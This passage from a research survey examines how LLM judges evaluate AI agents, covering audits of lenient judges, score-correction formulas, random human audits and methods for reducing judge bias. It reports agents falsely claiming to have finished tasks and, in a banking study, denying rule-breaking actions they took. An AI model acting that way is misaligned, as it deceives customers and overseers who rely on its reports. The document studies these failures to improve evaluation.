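A judge has to connect the allergy with items the customer chose earlier and with the order the agent then places to recognise the defect. A judge that looks mainly at the tone of the last reply could find nothing wrong with a polite confirmation. The rubric also had no safety category, so the system filed the case under brand voice, where a developer reading complaints would have little reason to expect a health risk.

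#### What the judge noticed

Half of the 30 patterns that human reviewers confirmed across the batches belong to types with no category in the rubric.

| Type of defect | Patterns | Category in the judge's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the cart or of what the customer is referring to | 8 | None |
| Wrong facts or misused tools | 8 | Partly covered by intent |
| Brand voice | 7 | Brand voice |
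| Breaking rules on confirmation or budget | 3 | None |
| Failing to recover, for example after a customer withdraws a request for help | 2 | None |
| Allergens and out-of-stock items | 2 | None |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses partly to the judge's narrow view. A judge that scores the latest reply can spot an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, but not an unrequested item that appeared in the cart three turns earlier. They rate the judge's chances of catching each type of error from "medium" to almost none, but give no counts to support these ratings.

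The judge's notes suggest that it often did detect such problems. It wrote a suspected-bug note on 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the confirmation step or the cart, the types it supposedly could not detect, and the judge scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice. None of the 125 conversations failed the gate, because the gate fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, gives no response or breaks a fixed rule. It doesn't use the judge's scores or notes, so a more capable judge would not have changed the gate's verdicts.

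It is less clear that the notes were right, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare them with the human findings. Two people separately labelled 80 of the test conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, which made 16 different conversations in total. If the judge wrote notes at the same rate on that sample, it would have flagged about 45 conversations, and neither person found a defect in nearly two thirds of that number. The comparison is rough because the sample may differ from the 220 and each person missed defects that the other found. Still, Zhang and colleagues propose failing conversations on the basis of the notes, which could replace a gate that accepts nearly everything with one that rejects more than half.

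#### Why a miss rate should change the reported figure

Zhang and colleagues argue that a judge's measured miss rate should be used to correct the reported quality, not just published beside it. Suppose a company reports defects in 10% of conversations, and its judge catches a fifth of defective conversations. If the judge never faults a sound conversation, the true defect rate is about 50%. If it wrongly faults 5% of sound conversations, the true rate is about 33%. The reported 10% is far too low in both cases, and a caveat about the judge leaves readers to calculate the correction themselves.

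A correction can't recover the true rate from a reported rate of zero, because there is nothing to scale up. The gate in the ordering system would report no quality defects whether 1% or 50% of conversations had one, so estimating the true rate requires independent evidence.

The argument is sound, but the study lacks the measurements needed to apply it. It did not measure false rejections, and the one-fifth figure is a share of recurring patterns, not of faulty conversations. A judge could catch a pattern by flagging just one of its many occurrences, so the two shares may be very different. Zhang and colleagues present the corrected figures only as an illustration.

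### Credit for work that never happened

*OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audited a judge whose scores helped rank 42 models on 233 tasks. The judge, Qwen3.5-VL-Plus, scored 4,096 of the 9,218 runs, sometimes with a program. Its prompt contained the task, the expected behaviour, a rubric and a summary of the run.

A program then flagged 182 positive scores that had little evidence of work behind them, based on how much text the agent had written, whether it had called a tool or written a file, and how many tokens the run had used. For each score, Claude Opus 4.6 read the execution record, the final files, the rubric, and the judge's score and explanation, and decided whether the evidence supported the score. It found 143 unsupported, and Liu and colleagues reset them to zero.

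| What the judge gave credit for | Local runs | Hosted runs |
|---|---|---|
| A run that repeated itself until it exhausted its context, the text a model can hold at once | 86 | 0 |
| An answer that appeared only in the judge's own grading instructions | 12 | 14 |
| A tool call written out as text and never executed | 20 | 0 |
| Incomplete or garbled output | 5 | 2 |
| Unfinished work in a run that timed out | 1 | 3 |
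| Total | 124 | 19 |

The unexecuted tool calls are the clearest example of a judge crediting an account of an action as if it were the action. An agent uses a tool by writing a request in a format that the surrounding software can execute. If the format is wrong, the software treats the request as ordinary text and doesn't run the tool. In one task, the agent had to work out which disease killed the author of a book shown in an image and save the answer in a file. It wrote something resembling a command to save the file, with the correct disease inside, but the judge gave it full marks even though it had created no file.

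That mistake did little harm, because a person could still read the answer. But if the support agent in the kettle example wrote out its refund command without running it, the customer would receive no money.

The judge also sometimes confused its reference answer with the agent's work. One agent reported no anomalies in a table of towns, but the judge praised it for finding an impossibly large area and a population of one, both of which appeared only in the rubric. Reference answers improved judges' accuracy in several earlier experiments, but they also make this kind of error possible.

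#### Local and hosted runs

The audit overturned 10.0% of the judge's scores for local models, which the researchers ran on their own hardware, and 0.7% of its scores for models hosted by commercial providers. These rates are based on 1,241 local runs and 2,855 hosted runs, totals inferred from the numbers of tasks and models. Much of the difference comes from the 86 repetitive runs. All the local models ran on a single graphics processor with a limited context, which some of them used up by repeating themselves.

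The gap doesn't show that the judge was more lenient towards local models, since they failed more often and so gave it more faulty runs to accept. Without the audit, though, the judge's errors would have made the weaker models look better and the gap between local and hosted models look smaller.

#### What this audit could find

The audit reviewed only positive scores, so it could find false acceptances but not false rejections. It could also miss an agent that made many tool calls but saved a file with the wrong contents, because such a run shows plenty of activity. So if Claude's decisions were correct, at least 143 scores were unsupported.

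Those decisions came from another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose prompt contained a question about whether the first judge had "hallucinated" and a list of ways it might have done so. This may have encouraged Claude to find fault, although it upheld 39 of the 182 scores. Claude was also among the 42 models tested and may have reviewed some of its own runs. Its prompt called for the agent's transcript, while the first judge's called for a summary, so some of Claude's corrections may reflect better evidence rather than better judgment.

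Human experts scored 100 runs as a check. The average gap between their scores and the judge's was 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the audit reduced it to 0.049. This reduction totals 4.9 points over the 100 runs. Correcting one run can remove at most one point, so the audit must have corrected at least five of them. It may not have corrected many more, since it changed only 3.5% of all the judge's scores.

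### False claims of completion

Agents can also claim in their final reply to have finished work they did not do. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* examines these claims in 9,876 runs from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that checks the final state of a database. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 (36%) ended with a false claim of success. The study identified these claims by matching phrases in the closing message, and a human reviewer agreed with 91.5% of 200 sampled labels. False claims appeared in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but only 3% of failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer can check the state independently.

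Five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read a sample of runs and decided whether the agent had completed each task. The study scored them by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen genuine one; chance is 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64, with the closing message removed, and scored 0.58 with the message included. Giving it the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not raise its best score. A simple classifier that counts words and phrases reached about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training, but did much worse when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

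Two other comparisons in the study are unfair to the judges. The study reports that if people review the 10% of runs that each system rates most suspicious, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. But the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and 45% of the judge's, so even a perfect judge could find only 22% of them by flagging 10% of the runs.

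The other unfair comparison uses AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, where the best judge scored 0.54. Every run in that test had failed, and the runs differed only in whether the agent claimed success or admitted failure. A perfect judge would have called every run incomplete and scored 0.5.

The study attributes the judges' errors to confident language. The judges rated runs with a confident closing as more complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure, but the two groups may also differ in other ways. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) randomly chose whether judges of software repairs saw the agent's final message. Seeing it did not make any of the three judges significantly more likely to accept a failed repair. These judges could inspect the code, so they may have relied less on the agent's account of its work than judges of customer-service runs do.

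Judges can catch false claims when the evidence is plain. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the judge generally noticed when tool calls did not support an agent's claim of success. In one case, the agent wrote an email saying a handbook was attached, but the tool call had no attachment.

In some settings, agents deny actions they took more often than they claim actions they didn't take. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) studied agents in 3,120 simulated banking cases and found explicit claims of actions they had not taken in only 0.1%. But in 26% of the 287 cases where an agent broke a conduct rule, two LLM judges agreed that it had denied the action it took. Typically, the agent processed a withdrawal from a credit agreement after the deadline, then told the customer that the deadline had passed. A judge that read only the messages would see a correct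 refusal.

A judge can rely less on the agent's account if a program establishes the facts first. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the judge receives the agent's report and a computed list of the files whose contents the agent had seen. The judge only has to decide whether the report claims more than the list supports.

### Measuring errors in both directions

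*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviews 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures, the reverse of the OmniStepBench audit. It can find sound work that the benchmarks rejected, but not faulty work that they accepted. Each audit can find only one kind of error because it starts from one kind of verdict, so neither can establish whether an evaluator is biased towards acceptance.

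*RealClawBench* (2026), which takes its tasks from real developers' sessions with agents, compared a judge's verdicts with human labels. When given only the agent's output, the judge had a false acceptance rate of 21.0% and a false rejection rate of 64.9%. With evidence from the execution, the rates fell to 4.2% and 12.3%. Without that evidence, the judge erred mainly towards rejection, as Ghafouri's medical judges did when given only the final answer.

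Field audits find faults that experimenters might never think to plant, such as a gate that doesn't act on its judge's verdicts. In principle, they can also show how often faults occur in real use, but the two main audits can't, because the ordering tests favoured difficult conversations and OmniStepBench excluded easy tasks. Audits also lack the known labels and fault-free originals of planted-fault experiments, so it may be impossible to settle a disputed verdict with certainty. Companies can rarely publish their customers' conversations, so outsiders can't easily recheck the labels.

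A company could measure both errors in its own service by having people review random samples of accepted and rejected runs. This takes a lot of work if faults are rare. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of accepted runs are faulty, reviewers would have to check about 300 of them without finding a fault. Reviewers in *Counsel* needed 20 minutes per customer-service run, so at that rate the check would take about 100 hours.

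## Correcting the scores and retraining the judge

A developer who knows how often a judge errs can correct its reported success rate without changing the judge. The introduction gave the reported rate as $P = gH + (1-g)F$, where $g$ is the true share of sound work and $H$ and $F$ are the judge's acceptance rates for sound and faulty work. Collecting the terms in $g$ gives $P = F + g(H-F)$, and therefore

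$$g = \frac{P - F}{H - F}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The judge in the introduction has $H = 0.95$ and $F = 0.40$. The formula therefore corrects Agent A's reported 62% to $(0.62 - 0.40)/0.55 = 0.40$, its true rate, and Agent B's 73% to 60%.

The correction changes only the reported number, not the judge's leniency or discrimination.

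### How many labels the correction needs

People have to label some runs to supply $H$ and $F$. If the judge grades $n$ runs, and $H$ and $F$ come from $m_1$ sound and $m_0$ faulty labelled runs, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{H-F}\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n} + \frac{g^2H(1-H)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-g)^2F(1-F)}{m_0}}.$$

Dividing by $H-F$ magnifies every source of uncertainty, so the correction is least precise for the judges that most need it. The next table gives 95% margins of error for an agent with a true success rate of 40%, when $H$ and $F$ are estimated from 50 sound and 50 faulty runs.

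| Judge | Runs judged | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| $H$ = 95%, $F$ = 40% | 100 | ±23 |
| $H$ = 95%, $F$ = 40% | 10,000 | ±16 |
| $H$ = 60%, $F$ = 40% | 100 | ±69 |
| $H$ = 60%, $F$ = 40% | 10,000 | ±49 |

Judging a hundred times as many runs improves precision only slightly, because the 100 labels still limit it. The formula can also give an impossible corrected rate, such as −9% if the first judge reported 35%.

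A developer who labelled 100 randomly chosen runs of the agent's own and counted the sound ones would have a margin of about ±10 points, narrower than any in the table. The correction therefore saves work mainly when the same labels are reused for many agents, which requires $H$ and $F$ to be the same for all of them.

### When the error rates change between agents

Suppose Agent C, like Agent A, succeeds 40% of the time but writes more fluent records, and that the judge accepts 60% of its faulty runs instead of 40%. The judge then reports a success rate of $0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.60 = 74\%$. Correcting this with the old $F$ gives $(0.74 - 0.40)/0.55$, or 62%. Agent C therefore ranks above Agent B, whose true success rate is 20 points higher.

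Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, work out how large this error is in general. Let $H_0$ and $F_0$ be the judge's acceptance rates on the labelled runs, and $H_a$ and $F_a$ its rates on the agent under evaluation. As the samples grow, the corrected rate settles on $g + B$ instead of $g$, where

$$B = \frac{g(H_a - H_0) + (1-g)(F_a - F_0)}{H_0 - F_0}.$$

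For Agent C, the bias is $B = 0.60 \times 0.20/0.55$, or about 22 points. More data will not reduce it. Two agents swap places in the ranking whenever the difference between their biases exceeds the true gap between them.

This can happen even if the judge cannot tell which agent it is grading. Suppose it accepts 30% of faulty runs with terse records and 70% of those with fluent records, whichever agent produced them. If a quarter of the labelled faulty runs have fluent records, $F_0$ is 40%, and if three quarters of Agent C's faulty runs do, $F_a$ is 60%.

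Asking the judge several times may increase its bias. With a majority of three independent calls, the acceptance rates for faulty runs move apart, to about 22% for terse runs and 78% for fluent ones, and Agent C's bias grows from 22 points to 27. In other cases the bias shrinks, so Ameur and colleagues do not consider repeated judging a general fix.

Real agents seem to differ in this way. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the web-agent runs that Lù and colleagues collected. In that analysis, three judges accepted 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third but rejected most of those in the longest group, accepting only 18% to 48%. Correcting each agent's score with error rates from the other agents left errors between −18.6 and +9.7 points. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis. Length alone may not be the cause, since long runs may differ from short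 ones in other ways.

An obvious fix is to estimate $H$ and $F$ separately for each kind of trajectory, correct the scores within each kind, and then combine the results. For Agent C, separate corrections for terse and fluent runs would recover the true 40%. But each kind needs labelled examples of both sound and faulty work. In a simulation that sorted trajectories into 48 kinds by length, task and use of tools, 600 labels adequately covered only 21% of an agent's runs, and 4,800 labels covered 80%. The average error fell from 18.8 points to 7.7, which is still too large to distinguish agents of similar ability.

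When labels are missing, it may only be possible to give a range for the success rate. In one of the paper's examples, a fifth of the agent's runs have no labels. Those runs could all be faulty or all be sound, so the success rate is between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true value is 52.5%, but extrapolating from short trajectories gives 43.1%, which is below that range.

### Random human audits

Ameur and colleagues recommend that people review a random sample of each agent's own runs. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 of Agent C's runs and each has a 10% chance of going to a reviewer. On average, reviewers will audit 100 runs, including 36 faulty runs the judge accepted and 2 sound runs it rejected. The judge has overstated the success rate by 34 points, so the corrected estimate is $74\% - 34\% = 40\%$. This calculation does not use error rates from any other agent.

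The general estimator, called augmented inverse-probability weighting, is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i + \frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}(Y_i - m_i)\right].$$

Here $m_i$ is a prediction of whether run $i$ is sound, based on the judge's verdict and perhaps on features such as length. $Y_i$ is the reviewer's label, $\varphi_i$ is the probability of an audit, and $R_i$ is 1 if run $i$ is audited and 0 otherwise. $R_i/\varphi_i$ averages 1 over the random draw of audits, so the predictions cancel on average and only the true labels remain. Poor predictions therefore make the estimate noisier but do not bias it. This holds only if each prediction is made without using that run's own label and the reviewers' labels are correct.

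At this point the judge only reduces the number of labels needed, and a weak judge reduces it very little. For Agent C, 100 audited runs combined with the best prediction from the verdict alone are about as informative as 116 labels without a judge.

Reviewers can also audit runs with less certain outcomes more often, as long as every run keeps a known chance of selection. The most efficient rule would audit Agent C's accepted runs almost twice as often as its rejected ones, because about half of the accepted runs are sound but only 8% of the rejected ones are. But the gain is usually small. In the paper's simulation, auditing every run with equal probability gave a variance only 7.7% above the ideal, and a two-stage scheme that first estimated the best probabilities needed about 100,000 runs to remove half of that excess.

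Another simulation compared the methods on four agents and repeated the comparison 250 times.

| Method | Average error, in points | 95% intervals that contained the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same correction for every agent | 16.8 | 1.6% |
| Random audit, equal probabilities | 2.3 | 93.9% |
| Random audit, more reviews of uncertain runs | 2.1 | 95.0% |

The shared correction never ranked all four agents correctly, even with exact values of $H$ and $F$ for the labelled population. The size of its error depends on how much the simulated agents differ, so these figures can't be used to estimate the error on an actual leaderboard. The audit's advantage is easier to trust because it follows from the random selection.

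### Ranges instead of single ranks

A leaderboard that gives each agent a single rank hides the remaining uncertainty. Ameur and colleagues propose giving each agent a range of ranks instead. An agent's best possible rank is one plus the number of agents that are certainly better, and its worst is the total number of agents minus the number that are certainly worse. For example, if the success rates lie between 36% and 44% for Agent A, 56% and 64% for Agent B, and 40% and 60% for Agent C, then B is first or second, A is second or third, and C could have any rank.

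The intervals must also account for similarities between tasks. The researchers simulated eight equally good agents on 400 tasks from 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false claim of a difference in 18.8% of the simulations. Grouping the tasks by repository reduced that rate to 3.5%.

Ordinary 95% intervals are unreliable when developers check an audit repeatedly and stop once the result looks clear. In 200 simulated audits, these intervals contained the true value at every check only 53.5% of the time. The paper's alternative, a confidence sequence, did so 99.5% of the time, but it was wider. It is valid for a fixed version of one agent on independently drawn tasks, so developers have to start again if they update the agent.

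All of this is theory supported by simulation, and nobody has yet run the complete procedure with live judges. Ameur and colleagues have planned an experiment, but not run it, to test whether a trajectory's length itself changes a judge's error rates. The method was designed for agents' trajectories, but like the simple correction, it changes only the reported numbers.

### Bias-bounded evaluation

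Audits need people, but in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) try to limit the effect of bias without human labels. They measure how much an irrelevant change, such as new formatting, moves a judge's scores, then alter the scores so that such changes have little effect.

Let $D$ be a fixed batch of answers and $D'$ a copy with a random irrelevant change to one of them. If $M(D)$ is the list of altered scores, the guarantee is

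$$\Pr\big[\lVert M(D) - M(D')\rVert > \tau\big] \le \delta.$$

With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the values in the abstract, the list moves by more than half a point at most 1% of the time. (The experimental settings give $\tau$ as 0.05, which would be much stricter.)

The method first estimates $\Delta$, how much the original scores typically move. It then shrinks all the scores towards a central value and adds a little random noise. The guarantee requires $\tau > \Delta\sqrt{2/\delta}$ after the shrinking, so for these values of $\tau$ and $\delta$, $\Delta$ must be below about 0.035. If reformatting typically moves a score by half a point, the method must shrink every difference between scores to less than a fourteenth of its original size.

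Feuer and colleagues borrow the noise from differential privacy, where it hides the contribution of any one person's data. Its role here is harder to justify because independent noise makes two lists of scores differ more, so their theorem sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum. For a batch of 500 scores, the maximum standard deviation is about 0.014 points. The guarantee comes from shrinking the scores, which reduces true differences in quality along with the bias. Shrinking therefore does not help the judge tell good work from bad, and it does not make the judge less lenient if the pass mark shrinks with the scores.

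The guarantee also covers only one batch of answers and the kinds of change that the developer measured, plus unknown kinds whose effect is no larger. It limits the average effect, so a particular change can still have a large one. It also doesn't establish that the original scores were right. The paper's examples of irrelevant changes even include subtle errors that test whether a judge detects flaws. A guarantee that scores barely react to those errors would be undesirable, since a good judge should give the faulty version a lower score.

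The experiments used four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot queries, so they did not involve trajectories. The correlation between the altered scores and the original rankings ranged from 61% to 99%, and was above 80% for most combinations of judge and bias. For QwQ-32B and formatting, the paper gives both 88% and 81% for what seems to be the same result. A high correlation means the method preserved most of the original ranking, including any bias already in it. Developers may be able to use the method to see that a judge's scores are less precise than they look, but they can't use it to determine which agent is better.

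### Training a judge to ignore irrelevant cues

Retraining can change the verdicts themselves. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBiasBench to measure twelve biases and then trained judges to resist them. The benchmark has about 4,500 pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The researchers added a cue that might draw a judge to the wrong choice, for example by making the worse answer longer, more confident or richer in citations, and measured how many of the judge's correct choices became wrong.

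Among existing judges, the figure ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a model fine-tuned for judging. Spurious detail hardly affected Claude (1.7%), but attractive formatting affected it much more (22.1%). These rates include some changes due to chance, which Lukassen and colleagues subtracted in their tests.

For the training data, GPT-4o wrote additional answers that looked plausible but contained subtle errors and displayed one of the cues. It then checked that the preferred answer was still better. Judges that write out their reasoning were trained first to imitate examples from GPT-4o, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices. Reward models learned to score the preferred answer above both the ordinary alternatives and those with a cue.

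The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B as a judge that writes out its reasoning. "Ordinary training" is the same procedure without the examples that contain cues. The last four columns show results on general tests of judging.

| Training | Correct choices lost to cues | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 68.3% | 37.1% | 59.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary | 20.7% | 80.4% | 53.4% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
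| Bias-aware | 10.8% | 79.7% | 49.7% | 60.7% | 59.3% |

Bias-aware training halved the losses compared with ordinary training, but lowered scores on the general tests by 0.7 to 3.7 points. The loss fell even more for a reward model based on Llama 3.1-8B, from 31.2% to 9.3%. That model scored 4 points lower on JudgeBench but slightly higher on the other three tests. For Qwen2.5-7B, one pair with cues for every four ordinary pairs was enough. Using equal numbers gave no further protection and lowered its RMB score to 53.2%. Zhou and colleagues separate the results by type of cue only for judges without this training, so it is unclear which biases the training reduced most.

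Less encouragingly, the trained judges did better with the misleading cues than without them. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 72.1% on the original pairs to 77.4% on the altered ones, and the Llama reward model's rose from 77.2% to 83.7%. A judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well on both. In training, features such as confident wording had been added only to wrong answers, so the judges may have learned to treat them as signs of a wrong answer. The rewriting might also have made some of the worse answers easier to recognise. Adding the same features to the better answer would help separate these explanations, much as padding the better answer did for length bias.

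The training changes how well judges discriminate between answers, at least when the answers carry such cues. Its effect on leniency is unknown because the judges always chose between two answers. The researchers did not test it on trajectories. They also deliberately exclude failures to notice factual or logical mistakes, which they class as limits of ability rather than bias, so a trained judge could be much less influenced by citations and still miss a skipped eligibility check.

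### Bias inside the judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers each layer computes as the model processes a text. They took answers to 4,500 questions and added positive or negative cues, such as a claim that most reviewers found the answer helpful or unhelpful. Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10.

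Negative cues had the larger effect on every judge. They lowered Llama 3.1-8B's scores by 0.85 points on average, while the positive cues that tended to raise scores added only 0.24. For GPT-4.1, the changes were −0.36 and +0.02. One positive cue had the opposite effect on Llama. Telling it in a note that most reviewers had liked the answer lowered its average score from 5.84 to 5.38, whereas a note that the answer had been carefully revised raised the average to 6.61. Agents often make similar claims of careful revision about their own work.

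#### The causal test

The researchers compared the activations with and without a cue, using pairs in which the cue had changed the score by at least two points. The typical difference gives a direction $v$ for each kind of bias. They then changed the activations $h$ at one layer while the judge was working:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Adding the direction to the activations for an unaltered answer lowered its score, as the negative cue had done. Subtracting it when the cue was present restored the score to near its original level. The test covered three kinds of negative cue. At least 93% of the judge's outputs remained valid, so the intervention had not simply stopped the judge from working.

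A random direction of the same length had less than a tenth of the effect, but this is a weak test because most random directions have little to do with scoring. A direction from a different bias is a more informative comparison. It had 2 to 2.5 times less effect than the right direction and 2.8 to 4.5 times more than a random one. So the directions are partly specific to each bias and partly shared, and the shared part may simply lower scores in general. Xu and colleagues conclude that changing the direction is enough to change the score, but they don't claim that bias normally works only through that direction.

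Subtracting the direction could make a judge less harsh towards answers with a negative cue. It is unknown whether this would help the judge tell good answers from bad ones, because the test measured whether the score returned to the judge's own earlier one, which may have been wrong.

#### Detecting unreliable scores

The same directions can help predict when a cue will lower a score. A simple classifier used the activations' projections onto these directions to predict whether the score would fall by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used in training, it ranked a lowered score as more suspect than a fair one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model given only the text. A more complex classifier did better on the training benchmarks but reached only 75% on the new ones.

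The detector addresses false rejection by looking for undeservedly low scores. A detector for false acceptance would need training on scores that were too high. The existing detector also requires access to the judge's activations, which providers of proprietary models do not normally give, and the experiments used single answers, not trajectories. If a version for trajectories worked, developers could use it to decide which runs should have a higher chance of human review. The audit estimate would stay unbiased even if the detector were poor, as long as every run kept a known chance of review.
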